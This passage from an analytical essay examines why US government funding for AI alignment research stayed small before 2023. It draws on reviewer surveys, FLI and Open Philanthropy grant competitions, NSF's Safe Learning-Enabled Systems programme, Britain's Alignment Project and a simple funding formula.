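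The 7% estimate comes from a crude model and could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. It may be too low because reviewers rate the quality of a proposal as well as the importance of its topic, so a well-designed project on a subject they consider premature can still score highly. Officers also choose reviewers for their expertise, not at random, and a panel on safe robotics would probably have been friendlier than one on computer vision. The estimate may be too high because NSF funded only about a quarter of proposals, so one unenthusiastic reviewer out of three could be enough to get an application rejected. People who answer surveys about the future of AI may also be more interested in its risks than those who don't.

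Applicants also had some influence over how reviewers saw the topic. A proposal on "robots that infer human preferences" could describe the same experiments as one on preventing AI catastrophe without forcing reviewers to decide whether they believed in the catastrophe. A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues suggests how much the description mattered. It described AI safety broadly, including robustness and trustworthiness as well as following human intentions, and 68% of the machine learning researchers who replied wanted it to have more priority. Reviewers were therefore probably a serious obstacle to proposals about catastrophic risk, but a much smaller one to technical work useful for alignment.

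### What the grant records can show

There seems to be no public record of a government agency rejecting an alignment proposal. Applicants receive their reviews and could publish them, but no alignment researcher appears to have done so. Survey answers are therefore the best available evidence of how review panels would have judged such proposals.

Neither the federal grants named in alignment papers nor the 2022 workshop at Berkeley shows that a panel approved a research proposal on alignment.

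NSF publishes a searchable abstract for each award it makes, so an obvious test is to search for grants that started before 2023 and mention "value alignment", "AI alignment" or "AI safety". Nobody seems to have published the number of such grants or their total value. The results would need careful reading, because "value alignment" can mean agreement between a company and its employees, and "AI safety" appears in work on self-driving cars. The search might also miss relevant grants, since an applicant who wanted to avoid an argument with reviewers might have used none of these phrases. It would not find a fellowship such as Hadfield-Menell's, because NSF awards the money to the university for a group of students.

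The Federation of American Scientists' sample can't establish how much alignment research NSF funded. It covered only about a tenth of the abstracts each year. If NSF had made ten alignment awards between 2018 and 2022, the sample would have had about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing all of them. The analysts also had no separate category for alignment.

### What officials knew

Senior officials knew about alignment by 2016. That summer, the White House science office held four public workshops on AI, including one on safety and control in Pittsburgh with Carnegie Mellon University. It also asked for public comments, and MIRI submitted one. The White House report that followed in October discussed the risks of superintelligent AI. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints the central passage, in which a committee of officials concluded that long-term concerns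 about such systems "should have little impact on current policy". They argued that near-term policy should be almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. In their view, the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to tackle present problems with security, privacy and safety while investing in research on longer-term capabilities.

Agencies' behaviour over the next six years fits this reasoning very well. They funded verification, explanation and security, and left alignment to the standing programmes. Officials judged that adjacent research would prepare the country for both kinds of risk. Leech holds much the same view, and those who reject it would think the officials were mistaken.

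At least one senior official cared about catastrophic risk. Jason Matheny, who directed IARPA from 2015 to 2018, had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. He also helped to lead work on the 2016 plan, which may explain why its paragraph on long-term safety closely matched the safety community's concerns. IARPA announced TrojAI a few months after he left, so the agency probably planned it while he was in charge. Officials' ignorance or indifference cannot have been the only obstacle if an agency with a sympathetic director offered a programme on sabotaged models but none on alignment.

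Karnofsky did not name the government funders he thought were under "heavy constraints" in 2016, or describe the constraints. One was probably the agency's mission. IARPA has to serve the intelligence agencies and DARPA the armed forces, so a programme manager must explain what either would gain. Another was probably the need for measurable progress. DARPA expects its managers to specify a programme's "mid-term and final exams" in advance. Its Explainable AI programme could test whether users made better decisions, but it is much harder to design a test for aligning systems that do not exist yet.

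These constraints applied less to NSF, which funds basic research and has no military customer to satisfy. Its programme officers could recommend an unusual proposal against a panel's ranking, approve an EAGER grant without outside reviewers or argue internally for a new solicitation. There is almost no evidence of what they thought about alignment before NSF paid for the Berkeley workshop in 2022. Many officers are professors on leave from their universities for a few years, so their opinions were probably close to those in the surveys: most would have thought the problem was real, and most would have thought other work should come first.

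## What happened when money was offered for AI safety research

Grant records can't show how many researchers would have applied if an agency had asked for alignment research. Open competitions are better evidence, because a funder that advertised money for the work should have received few good proposals if few people could or would do it. FLI and Open Philanthropy ran three such competitions before 2023, and the American and British governments have run their own since.

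| Competition | Money awarded | Applications | Awards | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, 2015 | About $7 million | About 300 | 37 | Mostly academics new to the subject |
| FLI, 2018 | $2 million | No figure available | 10 | University researchers, about half already writing about AGI |
| Open Philanthropy, deep learning, 2022 | $14.5 million | No figure available | 24 | Mostly machine learning academics |
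| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, first round, 2023 | $10.9 million | No figure available | 11 | Mostly specialists in control, robotics and verification |
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project, 2025 | £27 million | More than 800 | 60 | Researchers from many fields |

### Three hundred applications in 2015

In January 2015, FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Many leading AI researchers signed it, and Elon Musk then pledged $10 million. FLI offered about $6 million of this in a first round of grants for research projects and a centre on policy and forecasting. Open Philanthropy regarded these as the first grants explicitly meant for mainstream academics working on the subject.

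FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, had not known how many applications to expect on such short notice. By 30 March, about 300 teams had asked for a total of about $100 million, which Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, called an overwhelming response. FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals by 17 May. On 1 July, Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, announced that 37 teams would share about $7 million over three years. FLI therefore funded about 12% of the applicants and roughly half of those it invited to submit full proposals.

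FLI's grants were smaller than NSF's. Of the $7 million, $1.5 million was for the centre, at Oxford, and about $450,000 was for conferences and education, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. That left about $158,000 for each of the 32 research projects, or $53,000 a year if they all lasted three years, about a third of the median NSF computer science award. After overhead, the average FLI application was worth

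0.12 × $158,000 / 1.15 ≈ $16,500

to the research itself. The same sum for NSF, with a 23% success rate, three years at $166,000 and 55% overhead, gives about $74,000. The comparison flatters NSF, because three-quarters of FLI's applicants never had to write a full proposal. But it is hard to explain 300 applications by the money alone. Many of the applicants presumably wanted to work on the subject, or thought that other funders would not pay for it. Francesca Rossi, a winner who was then president of a leading international AI conference, said the programme "fills a gap in the overall scenario of international funding programs".

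### The overhead cap and the advice to ask for less

FLI limited overhead to 15%. On a $100,000 grant, this left about $22,000 more for the project than a 55% rate would have, but the researcher first had to persuade the university to accept less than its usual rate. Open Philanthropy found that some applicants did not know whether or when to negotiate this with their institutions.

FLI also told the finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. This advice came from the AI experts who had reviewed the first-round applications, and it let FLI fund more projects. Many of the winning projects had budgets of around $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy thought was less than one graduate student cost. Musk had also required FLI to spend his money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, which made it difficult to fund short projects. Open Philanthropy's staff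 helped rearrange about ten budgets to fit this schedule.

Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing because the likely grant did not justify writing a long proposal. They stayed in, but some applicants with strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets had contributed, although it did not get to ask the people who left. It thought small budgets might also partly explain why so few winning projects involved deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which was then the most active part of AI research.

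Because of these withdrawals, the competition understates how many researchers an agency could have attracted. NSF paid universities their full overhead and typically awarded about three times as much a year, so an NSF solicitation on the same topics would probably have kept some of the people who found FLI's terms unattractive.

### More good proposals than money, but few very strong ones

Open Philanthropy was considering a contribution to the competition, so its staff reviewed the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and later a co-founder of Anthropic. They concluded that FLI would have to reject a number of promising proposals if it had only $6 million. Open Philanthropy therefore added $1,186,000, which was enough to fund every proposal that the review panel rated among the strongest.

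About eight of the 37 winning projects would have missed the cut-off without the extra money, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Based on their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. So FLI still had good projects left to fund at $6 million. It may have been close to running out at $7 million, at least by the panel's standards and with budgets this small.

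FLI asked its reviewers how many first-round proposals were of high quality and gave Open Philanthropy an estimate. When Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals, they thought them strong overall but found "significantly fewer very strong proposals" than the estimate had implied. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that FLI, which was hoping for a donation at the time, had a reason to present the competition favorably.

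Open Philanthropy had reasons to judge the proposals generously. *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, disclosed many ties between staff and applicants. Five applicants had links to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where a staff member involved in the decision had worked. Two proposals came from MIRI, whose former director had become a GiveWell analyst. Another applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy. Even so, Open Philanthropy counted fewer very strong proposals than FLI's reviewers apparently did.

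The reviewers' response also gives some indication of how an agency's panel might have responded. They were mostly professors, with some experts from industry, and they evidently did not dismiss the subject. However, FLI had chosen them, and they compared safety proposals only with one another, whereas a panel in one of NSF's standing programmes would have compared them with proposals on other subjects.

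Reviewers also disagreed about which safety proposals were good. Amodei argued for 11 proposals that Open Philanthropy believed would otherwise have failed in the first round. Ten passed that round, and the panel eventually funded four. Most NSF panels would have had no such advocate for a proposal that appealed mainly to people worried about advanced AI.

### Who won in 2015

The table sorts the 37 winners by the post they held in 2015 and by whether they had already worked on alignment or catastrophic risk from AI. The count is rough because a few people were changing jobs and others had written about machine ethics or autonomous weapons, which the table does not count as alignment.

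| Post in 2015 | Winners | Already worked on alignment or catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant professor or above, or the equivalent | 19 | 2 |
| Other post or studentship at a university or research institute | 12 | 4 |
| Non-profit or independent | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 37 | 12 |

Russell and Bostrom were the two professors with a record in the field. The four in the middle row included Christiano and Steinhardt, who were still doctoral students. The last row included staff of MIRI and of the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that teaches reasoning skills and has close ties to the safety community. Some of these grants were small. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported that $49,310 from FLI and a smaller grant from Oxford would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

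The other 17 professors are the strongest evidence against the idea that few academics would apply. Fourteen of them worked in the United States, where only about three professors worked mainly on alignment at the time. The 14 included Thomas Dietterich, president of the main American AI society, and Manuela Veloso, a past president. All 14 could have led an NSF grant, and most worked in areas of computer science that NSF routinely funded.

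Most of these professors, though, proposed adjacent safety research or studies of AI's effects on society. Alex Aiken wanted to prove that software for reasoning about probabilities was correct. Dietterich planned algorithms that detect situations their designers did not foresee, then act cautiously and ask a person for help. Peter Asaro studied who should be liable for harm caused by autonomous machines. Vincent Conitzer's plan to build an AI system that makes plausible moral judgements was closer to alignment. So was another project, which the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* describes as an attempt to stop planning algorithms from causing harmful side effects.

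People already in the field did most of the work on the core problems. Russell, Christiano and Owain Evans led projects on value learning, and MIRI received $250,000 to study how to keep highly capable systems aligned with human interests, including how to build systems that do not resist correction. FLI's money therefore attracted many new people to adjacent research but only a few to alignment in the narrow sense. Two more years of funding might have changed this, since professors who start with robustness may later take up harder questions.

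In 2017, Open Philanthropy judged four of the 37 projects particularly likely to help the field grow. It thought nine others probably would not have happened without FLI and were promising enough that it might have funded them itself. Eight grants went to people or groups in the effective altruism movement who it thought were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway. It doubted that it would have funded any of the six projects on policy and strategy. Its assessment suggests that about a third of the awards were good new additions to the field, though it stressed that it had not examined the projects in depth.

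Grantees reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and took part in or organised 87 workshops. They did academic work that journals and conferences would accept, which MIRI had struggled to do alone.

### A programme director who came asking

According to Open Philanthropy, Hector Munoz-Avila, a programme director at NSF, contacted Russell partly because of FLI's open letter. Russell then argued for language similar to FLI's in a call for research on systems that monitor and assess themselves, under NSF's Robust Intelligence programme. Open Philanthropy did not know whether the competition itself had prompted the contact.

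At least one NSF official was therefore looking for advice on AI safety within about two years of the letter, and acted on some of it. This counts against a strong version of the view that agencies were unreceptive. But the resulting call fell well short of a solicitation on alignment, and there are no figures on how many alignment researchers responded to it. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics such as Russell might have more influence over NSF's and DARPA's calls than it had expected. If so, agencies asked for little alignment research partly because few prominent professors were asking them to.

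### FLI's second round

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) narrowed its 2018 competition to making AGI safe and beneficial because it thought that most of the new money for AI safety was going to short-term problems. It wanted to fund work too long-term, speculative or far from the mainstream for other funders. In its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), FLI told applicants that a good candidate for one of its grants would generally not be a good candidate for NSF or DARPA, and vice versa. This is only a private funder's opinion, but by then FLI had read 300 applications and used academic reviewers to judge them.

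Applying was easy. The first stage required a summary of 200 to 500 words, a short draft budget and a CV. Anyone could be principal investigator, even without academic credentials or publications, and FLI offered to help people without an institution find an organisation to administer the grant. It kept the 15% limit on overhead but expected to award $50,000 to $400,000 per project.

*$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists ten grant winners, who received $200,000 each on average. All ten were at universities, six of them American, although eligibility was open to people outside academia. About half were already writing about AGI or its risks, such as Marcus Hutter, who received $276,000 to study how to control an idealised general intelligence. Others came from robotics, machine learning and cognitive science. Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford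 proposed to learn models of people's preferences so that AI systems could work with them safely.

Stefano Ermon, also at Stanford, won grants in both rounds. In 2015 he proposed more reliable methods for reasoning about probabilities, a typical project adjacent to alignment. By 2018 his subject was value alignment and inverse reinforcement learning (inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour). This is only one case, but it suggests that some of the newcomers of 2015 could become alignment researchers if funding continued.

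FLI did not publish the number of applications, so the 2018 round is weak evidence of how many good applicants there were. The round used half of the $4 million that FLI had held back from Musk's donation in 2015. FLI may have lacked strong proposals on AGI or had other plans for the rest.

### Open Philanthropy's call for deep learning projects

Few of FLI's 2015 grants involved deep learning, but seven years later Open Philanthropy required it in its call for alignment projects. In April 2022 it made 24 awards, most of them to professors of ordinary machine learning or language processing. The awards averaged $602,000, nearly four times the average FLI research project grant in 2015.

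Of the 24, seven worked on better ways to train AI systems with human feedback and seven on making systems truthful and honest, two of the research directions Open Philanthropy had listed. The first group included Yoav Artzi at Cornell and Greg Durrett at the University of Texas, and the second included David Blei at Columbia. These topics are closer to alignment than most of what FLI's newcomers proposed, because a system that tells users what they like to hear instead of what is true is pursuing the wrong goal. David Bau at Northeastern later received another $562,128 to study the inner workings of large language models, so Open Philanthropy was evidently satisfied with at least some of the results.

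The awards came seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they show that well-qualified American professors were willing to work on alignment before the subject became famous. Open Philanthropy has not published the number of applicants, and it may have encouraged some of the winners to apply.

They are also weak evidence about 2015. Larger grants may have attracted deep learning researchers, but the problems had changed too. By 2022 many laboratories had systems that could hold a conversation and mislead people in it, which no language researcher had in 2015. Only about two of the 24 had also won an FLI grant in 2015. One was Michael Wellman at Michigan, who had studied AI threats to the financial system.

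### NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme

NSF announced its first dedicated AI safety programme on 27 February 2023, after about a year of negotiation. It planned to spend $20 million in two rounds, in 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy, a private donor closely linked to the safety community, supplied $5 million of that.

The programme covered more alignment research than its name suggests. "Learning-enabled systems" are systems with machine learning components, such as a self-driving car or a chatbot. NSF wanted researchers to prevent several kinds of bad behaviour, including "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is a fair description of misalignment. It also invited methods for reverse-engineering a model's internal logic to find behaviour that testing would miss. It excluded research on defending AI against attackers, and any project that improved safety only as a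 by-product of better performance on standard tasks.

Applicants had to explain what safety meant for their system, state the conditions under which it would hold and show how they would check it. Grants of up to $800,000 could last three years. Grants of up to $1.5 million could last four, but the team had to test its methods on an actual system. Each researcher could take part in only one proposal per deadline. NSF barred employees of Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation from any role in a proposal.

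These requirements suited control engineers, who already specify the conditions under which an aircraft or robot will stay within safe limits. They were harder for alignment researchers to meet, because many had neither a precise specification nor an existing system to test.

In its first round, NSF made 11 awards worth $10.9 million. It had expected to make about nine, worth $10 million, so it apparently received enough good proposals to spend slightly more than planned. The number of proposals does not seem to be public. If NSF funded its usual 24%, it received about 46, but success rates in new programmes can be very different. Michael Littman, who ran one of the NSF divisions involved, told Federal News Network that the agency had received "some really fantastic proposals", but he was describing his own programme and gave no number.

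The awards listed by NSF went mostly to the people the requirements suited:

- Eight of the 11 were on control, robotics, verification or safe reinforcement learning. They included safety monitors for robots at Princeton, stress tests for self-driving software at Virginia, and a project on power systems at Virginia Tech and Berkeley.
- One, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was on detecting data unlike anything a system saw in training.
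- Two were on generative AI. Researchers at Harvard sought mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behaviour in the near and long term. A team from UCLA and Illinois planned to check and enforce safety constraints on what AI systems generate, partly to align them with human values.

Two of the 11 awards involved the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory, one for work by Nikolai Matni and George Pappas and the other involving Dinesh Jayaraman (Mallon, 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*). Berkeley was a partner in two projects. NSF's announcement doesn't list the investigators, but the subjects, power systems and robots that adapt to new surroundings, suggest that the Berkeley researchers were control engineers rather than members of its alignment group.

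Alignment donors helped create this programme, but control engineers appear to have won most of its awards. This is not good evidence that reviewers were biased against alignment. Only about six American professors had alignment as a main subject at the end of 2022. If all six had applied separately and succeeded at NSF's usual rate, they would have won one or two awards. Two of the 11 awards went to generative AI projects close to alignment, which is about what one would expect with so few alignment professors and so many control engineers.

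The programme was also small by NSF's standards. The agency spent more than $800 million on AI in fiscal year 2023, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*. Excluding Open Philanthropy's share, NSF's contribution to the programme averaged $7.5 million a year, a little under 1% of its AI spending that year.

### Britain's Alignment Project

The largest public test was in Britain, where the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI systems and funds research on their risks, opened applications for its Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. Researchers had only six weeks to apply, until 10 September, according to the institute's *How to apply*.

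The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. It worked with the shortlisted teams on their plans and budgets before outside experts judged the full proposals. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced 60 winners, about 7.5% of applicants. This was a lower success rate than in FLI's first competition, although much more money was available. The funding totalled £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project.

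This was an alignment programme in the narrow sense, since applicants had to address how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, or how to stop systems that do. In its call, the institute also sought people who had never considered the subject. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, won a grant to apply the theory of incentives and information to controlling AI. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on making the results of AI training easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system that judges how reliable its information is and has as little agency as possible.

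The British government paid for only part of this. The first call offered a little over £15 million, and new partners later added £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, several foundations and public bodies in Canada and Australia also contributed. The original £15 million (about $20 million) alone exceeded Open Philanthropy's technical alignment and oversight grants in 2024, which Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated at roughly $12 million.

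A related British programme on systemic safety, which covers the risks of AI in the settings where people use it, drew more than 300 applications from universities, businesses and non-profits. External reviewers shortlisted 82, and the UK AI Security Institute funded 20. Neither programme had trouble finding applicants, but this has not guaranteed regular funding. The institute had planned to open another alignment round in the summer after the first awards, but later said in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

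### Whether later interest says anything about earlier years

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. NSF had started negotiating its programme before then, but researchers wrote their proposals afterwards, when AI safety was in the news and anyone could try a capable chatbot. Littman said NSF was trying to "respond to the moment". The British applicants of 2025 also had a much larger research community to join. These application numbers are therefore poor evidence of how many people would have answered an alignment solicitation in 2016.

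FLI's first competition is better evidence for that period, and it drew a strong response for the money on offer. FLI advertised about $6 million and received about 300 applications, or about 50 per million dollars. The UK AI Security Institute advertised about $20 million and received just over 800, or about 40 per million. The comparison is rough because applications do not rise in proportion to funding and FLI's call was broader, covering law, economics and autonomous weapons. Still, these figures suggest that some academics were interested in the subject before ChatGPT.

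Some of that interest may not have been real, because applicants can relabel research they were already doing. Open Philanthropy became more worried about this after seeing how FLI's winners used their grants. In 2018 FLI warned that it would reject, or not renew, any project that recast existing research to fit the call. NSF's exclusion of projects that improve safety only as a by-product served a similar purpose. Outsiders cannot tell how well either funder enforced its rule, and the rejected applications are confidential.

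Relabelling probably inflated the totals of 300 and 800 applications by an unknown amount. It matters less for the count of FLI's winners, because if half of the 17 professors new to the subject had only relabelled existing work, eight or nine would remain. That is about twice the number of professors who had alignment as a main subject in 2016.

Researchers who relabeled adjacent work as AI safety for FLI could often have submitted the same project to NSF under its old name. Open Philanthropy's staff thought it fairly likely that some of the projects FLI funded would have found money elsewhere, but they were far from sure that most would have.

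## How much of the shortfall each cause explains

A rough formula combines the conditions for a grant:

yearly government funding = researchers × share eligible × share who apply × success rate × average award

The calculation assumes that each applicant sends one proposal a year, and it counts the whole award in the year the agency makes it. The shares of researchers who are eligible and who apply belong mainly to the supply-side explanation, and the success rate belongs to the demand-side one. Scope has no separate term because NSF's Robust Intelligence programme took proposals on almost any aspect of machine intelligence. A solicitation would have affected the other terms by attracting more researchers and applications and improving applicants' odds of success.

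### The formula with round numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 researchers, 20% are eligible, 25% of those apply, 20% of applicants succeed and each award is worth $500,000. Then 20 people could apply, five do, one wins, and the government spends $500,000 a year.

| What changes | Government funding a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.5 million |
| All the eligible researchers apply | $2 million |
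| Everyone is eligible and applies | $10 million |
| Only the success rate doubles, to 40% | $1 million |

The supply side looks more important here only because the invented figures leave more room for improvement there. The share of researchers who apply can rise fourfold, but a fourfold rise in the success rate would require the agency to fund 80% of alignment proposals, which no agency does in any field.

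The example also treats the terms as independent, which they probably were not. If doubling the success rate also doubled the number of applicants, friendlier reviewers would raise funding to $2 million, the same amount the government would spend if every eligible researcher applied and reviewers stayed as they were.

### Why the causes have no fixed shares

The shortfall can't be divided into percentages for causes such as eligibility and reluctance to apply. The factors multiply, so the effect of removing one obstacle depends on which others remain.

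In the example, funding would rise by $9.5 million a year if everyone were eligible and applied. The share of this gap that eligibility explains depends on which change is counted first, and both orders are correct. If eligibility comes first, it raises funding from $0.5 million to $2.5 million, and universal application then adds $7.5 million, so eligibility seems to explain 21% of the gap. If application comes first, it adds only $1.5 million, and eligibility adds the remaining $8 million, or 84%.

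One can make the shares add up to 100%, for instance by averaging the results from the two orders, which gives eligibility 53%. But the result still depends on the ceiling chosen for each factor. A ceiling of 100% makes sense for the share who apply but not for the success rate, and choosing 24% rather than 40% for the success rate would change every other factor's share of the shortfall. The method also fails when two factors are close to zero, because each is then enough to explain the missing money, and removing only one would recover almost none of it.

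### The formula with published figures

The number of researchers is uncertain. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a forum post from 2022, goes organisation by organisation and estimates 277 full-time technical researchers, with a range of 99 to 558. It also quotes other estimates for that year of 100 to 200.

About 49 of the 277 belonged to groups at American universities: 25 at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, eight each with Bowman and Steinhardt, five at MIT and three at Carnegie Mellon. That is 18%, close to the invented 20%, but most members of such groups could not normally lead a grant. The six American professors who had alignment as a main subject made up about 2%, and the looser count of a dozen professors about 4%. Another 44 researchers worked at five American non-profits on the list, which were formally eligible to apply for grants.

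The estimates below use three success rates: the computer science directorate's 24%, the 16% that survey answers from 2022 suggested for an alignment proposal, and 8%, which halves the survey figure to allow for error. They assume an award of $518,000, the value of a typical computer science grant in 2021. The high case assumes $694,000, which is based on the mean in NSF's *Merit Review Process Fiscal Year 2021 Digest* (2023) instead of the median. Nobody has measured the share of researchers who apply.

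| Input, for 2022 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 277 | 277 | 277 |
| Eligible | 6 professors (2%) | 12 professors (4%) | 12 professors and 44 non-profit staff (20%) |
| Share who apply (assumed) | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Success rate | 8% | 16% | 24% |
| Average award | $518,000 | $518,000 | $694,000 |
| Government funding a year | $62,000 | $0.5 million | $9.3 million |

The middle figure is half of McAleese's best guess of $1 million for all academic funding from sources other than effective altruism donors. The two are this close partly by luck, since the high figure is 150 times the low one. The high figure is also hard to believe, because every researcher at MIRI, Redwood and the other non-profits would have had to send NSF a proposal every year and do as well as an established computer science department. Without the non-profits, the high figure falls to $2 million.

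Even $9.3 million is only 13% of what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2022. So without a larger field, neither more eager applicants nor more receptive reviewers could have brought public funding close to the private total.

In 2016, NSF funded 19% of computer science proposals from newcomers and 25% of those from earlier grant holders (NSF 2017). Among proposals with the same review scores, the two groups had about equal success, so newcomers did worse overall because reviewers scored their proposals lower. In 2021, NSF also turned down nearly 1,500 proposals across all sciences that had scored at least as well as the average funded proposal. Even if someone had published a few rejected alignment proposals, they would therefore have been weak evidence that agencies were hostile to the field.

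### Whether the field was fixed or could grow

So far the number of researchers has been a given. The choice between the two explanations turns mostly on whether that is right.

If the size of the field is taken as fixed, the small number of researchers seems to be the main cause of the shortfall. About three American professors worked mainly on alignment when FLI ran its first competition. If all three had sent NSF a proposal, they would have won roughly $0.3 million a year, given the directorate's 2016 success rate of 23% and typical award of about $450,000.

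If a solicitation could draw in academics from nearby fields, the lack of one looks decisive, because it also kept the number of researchers small. Fifteen of FLI's 37 winners in 2015 were professors at American universities. If its 300 applicants had the same mix, about 120 were such professors. At the same success rate and award size, they would have received 28 awards worth about $12 million, which is forty times as much, entirely because there are more researchers. This is an upper estimate, since professors may have been more common among the winners than among the unsuccessful applicants, and some applicants had only relabelled their work.

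The best evidence on how far a call for proposals can change what scientists work on comes from medicine. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers 2019) studied calls from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, that set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. It compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. Myers estimated that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million in funding to change research direction by 30%, a shift that was common in his data.

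Scientists mostly applied to calls close to their existing work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), ranking in the top 1% for similarity to a call affected whether a scientist applied about 100 times as much as ranking at the 80th percentile did, while the money on offer mattered much less. But Myers (2020) also found in *The Elasticity of Science* that targeted calls seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

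FLI's research grants averaged $158,000, about a twenty-fifth of Myers's $4 million. If computer scientists were as hard to draw into new subjects as medical researchers, hardly any of FLI's grantees would have moved far from their earlier work. Computer scientists are probably easier to draw in, since a new topic in machine learning rarely needs a new laboratory. Still, Myers's results fit what happened in 2015, when most of the newcomers stayed close to their old subjects.

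With a solicitation, the agency sets the total funding first, and the success rate adjusts to the number of applicants. In a standing programme, the total depends on how many proposals come in and how many succeed. The established field alone could not have filled the $10.9 million first round of NSF's 2023 safety programme. Each researcher could join only one proposal, so six professors could have sent at most six for about nine planned awards.

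Two of the 11 awards in that round went to projects close to alignment. Each was just under $1 million, so together they came to about what a dozen professors would have won if they had all applied to NSF's ordinary programmes and reviewers had treated them like other applicants. The solicitation therefore brought in about as much money for alignment in the narrow sense as full participation by researchers might have without it, and about five times as much for adjacent research.

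This comparison rests on a single round whose rules suited control engineers. A call written for alignment, as Britain's was in 2025, might have drawn more people to the core problems. But a call that rejects most applicants can also discourage researchers. According to GiveWell, Open Philanthropy added money to FLI's competition partly because talented applicants might otherwise become demoralised and lose interest in AI safety.

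### Three periods

The factor closest to zero changed over the period. The table estimates what NSF would have awarded if every eligible American professor had sent it one alignment proposal a year and reviewers had been neutral. The last column adds professors from nearby fields who are known to have accepted private money for AI safety work.

| Period | American alignment professors | If all had applied | With known newcomers |
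|---|---|---|---|
| To 2014 | 3 at most | $0.3 million a year | No evidence |
| 2015 to 2020 | 3 or 4 | $0.3 million to $0.4 million a year | $1.9 million a year |
| 2021 to 2022 | 6 | $0.7 million a year | $2.6 million a year |

#### To 2014

Of the factors that limited funding, the number of eligible researchers was closest to zero. Three professors who won every grant they applied for would have brought in about $1.5 million a year, so reviewers' attitudes could not have cost the field more than that. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, by the same writer as the 2022 count, estimated that the whole field had about 50 people in 2015, but a commenter who was around then guessed at most 30, and the writer agreed that 50 was too high. The analysis assumed that each organisation had always had its present number of staff, so it counted 30 people at DeepMind in 2010.

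We can be fairly sure that few people worked on alignment this early, but not why. No funder had yet asked mainstream academics to work on it, so nobody knows how many would have agreed. Neither distrust of government nor private funding is a likely cause in this period.

#### 2015 to 2020

Eligible alignment researchers were still very few, but FLI's competition showed that funding could increase their number several times over. In 2015, 14 American professors new to the subject received FLI grants, which makes 18 with the four already in the field. One proposal from each would have won about $1.9 million a year, or $1.1 million if half of the newcomers had only relabelled their research and are left out. Either would have been a sizeable sum when, by Farquhar's count, spending on the whole field was about $9 million.

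Agencies issued no solicitation during this period that would have kept these people in the field, although federal officials had accurately described the problem in their 2016 plan. Reviewers could also have had a large effect. At the 7% success rate that the 2016 survey suggests for alignment proposals, the 18 professors would have won less than $0.6 million.

Agencies almost certainly issued no solicitation for alignment research. A solicitation might not have enlarged the core of the field, though, since Myers's results suggest that many newcomers would have returned to their old subjects when the grants ended.

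#### 2021 to 2022

The eligible share was about 2%, the smallest number in the formula for these years, mainly because private money had enlarged the field outside universities. In the 2022 list of organisations, nine had started in 2021 or 2022. They employed 69 of the 277 researchers, and none was a university. There were perhaps ten times as many alignment researchers as in 2015, but only twice as many American professors among them. This comparison is rough because the two headcounts used different methods.

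For public money, the share of researchers who applied probably mattered more. Open Philanthropy's 2022 awards went to 17 American professors, 15 of whom were not among the six counted earlier. That makes 21 people who could have led an NSF grant and were willing to work on alignment. At NSF's usual rate, they would have won about $2.6 million a year, several times the $0.5 million in the middle case above. Private grants gave many of them a reason not to apply.

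Any estimate for these two years deserves low confidence, because the period is short and nobody outside NSF knows how many of the 21 sent it an alignment proposal. NSF was negotiating its safety programme by 2022, and *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research* calls Open Philanthropy's support "essential" to creating it. The government's first dedicated call therefore owed a good deal to a private donor, which makes supply and demand hard to separate.

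### The two explanations at their best

Supporters of the supply-side explanation can point out that if NSF had accepted every proposal six professors could submit in a year, the total in 2022 would have been only about $3 million. The professors had an open programme to apply to, and nobody has produced a rejected alignment proposal.

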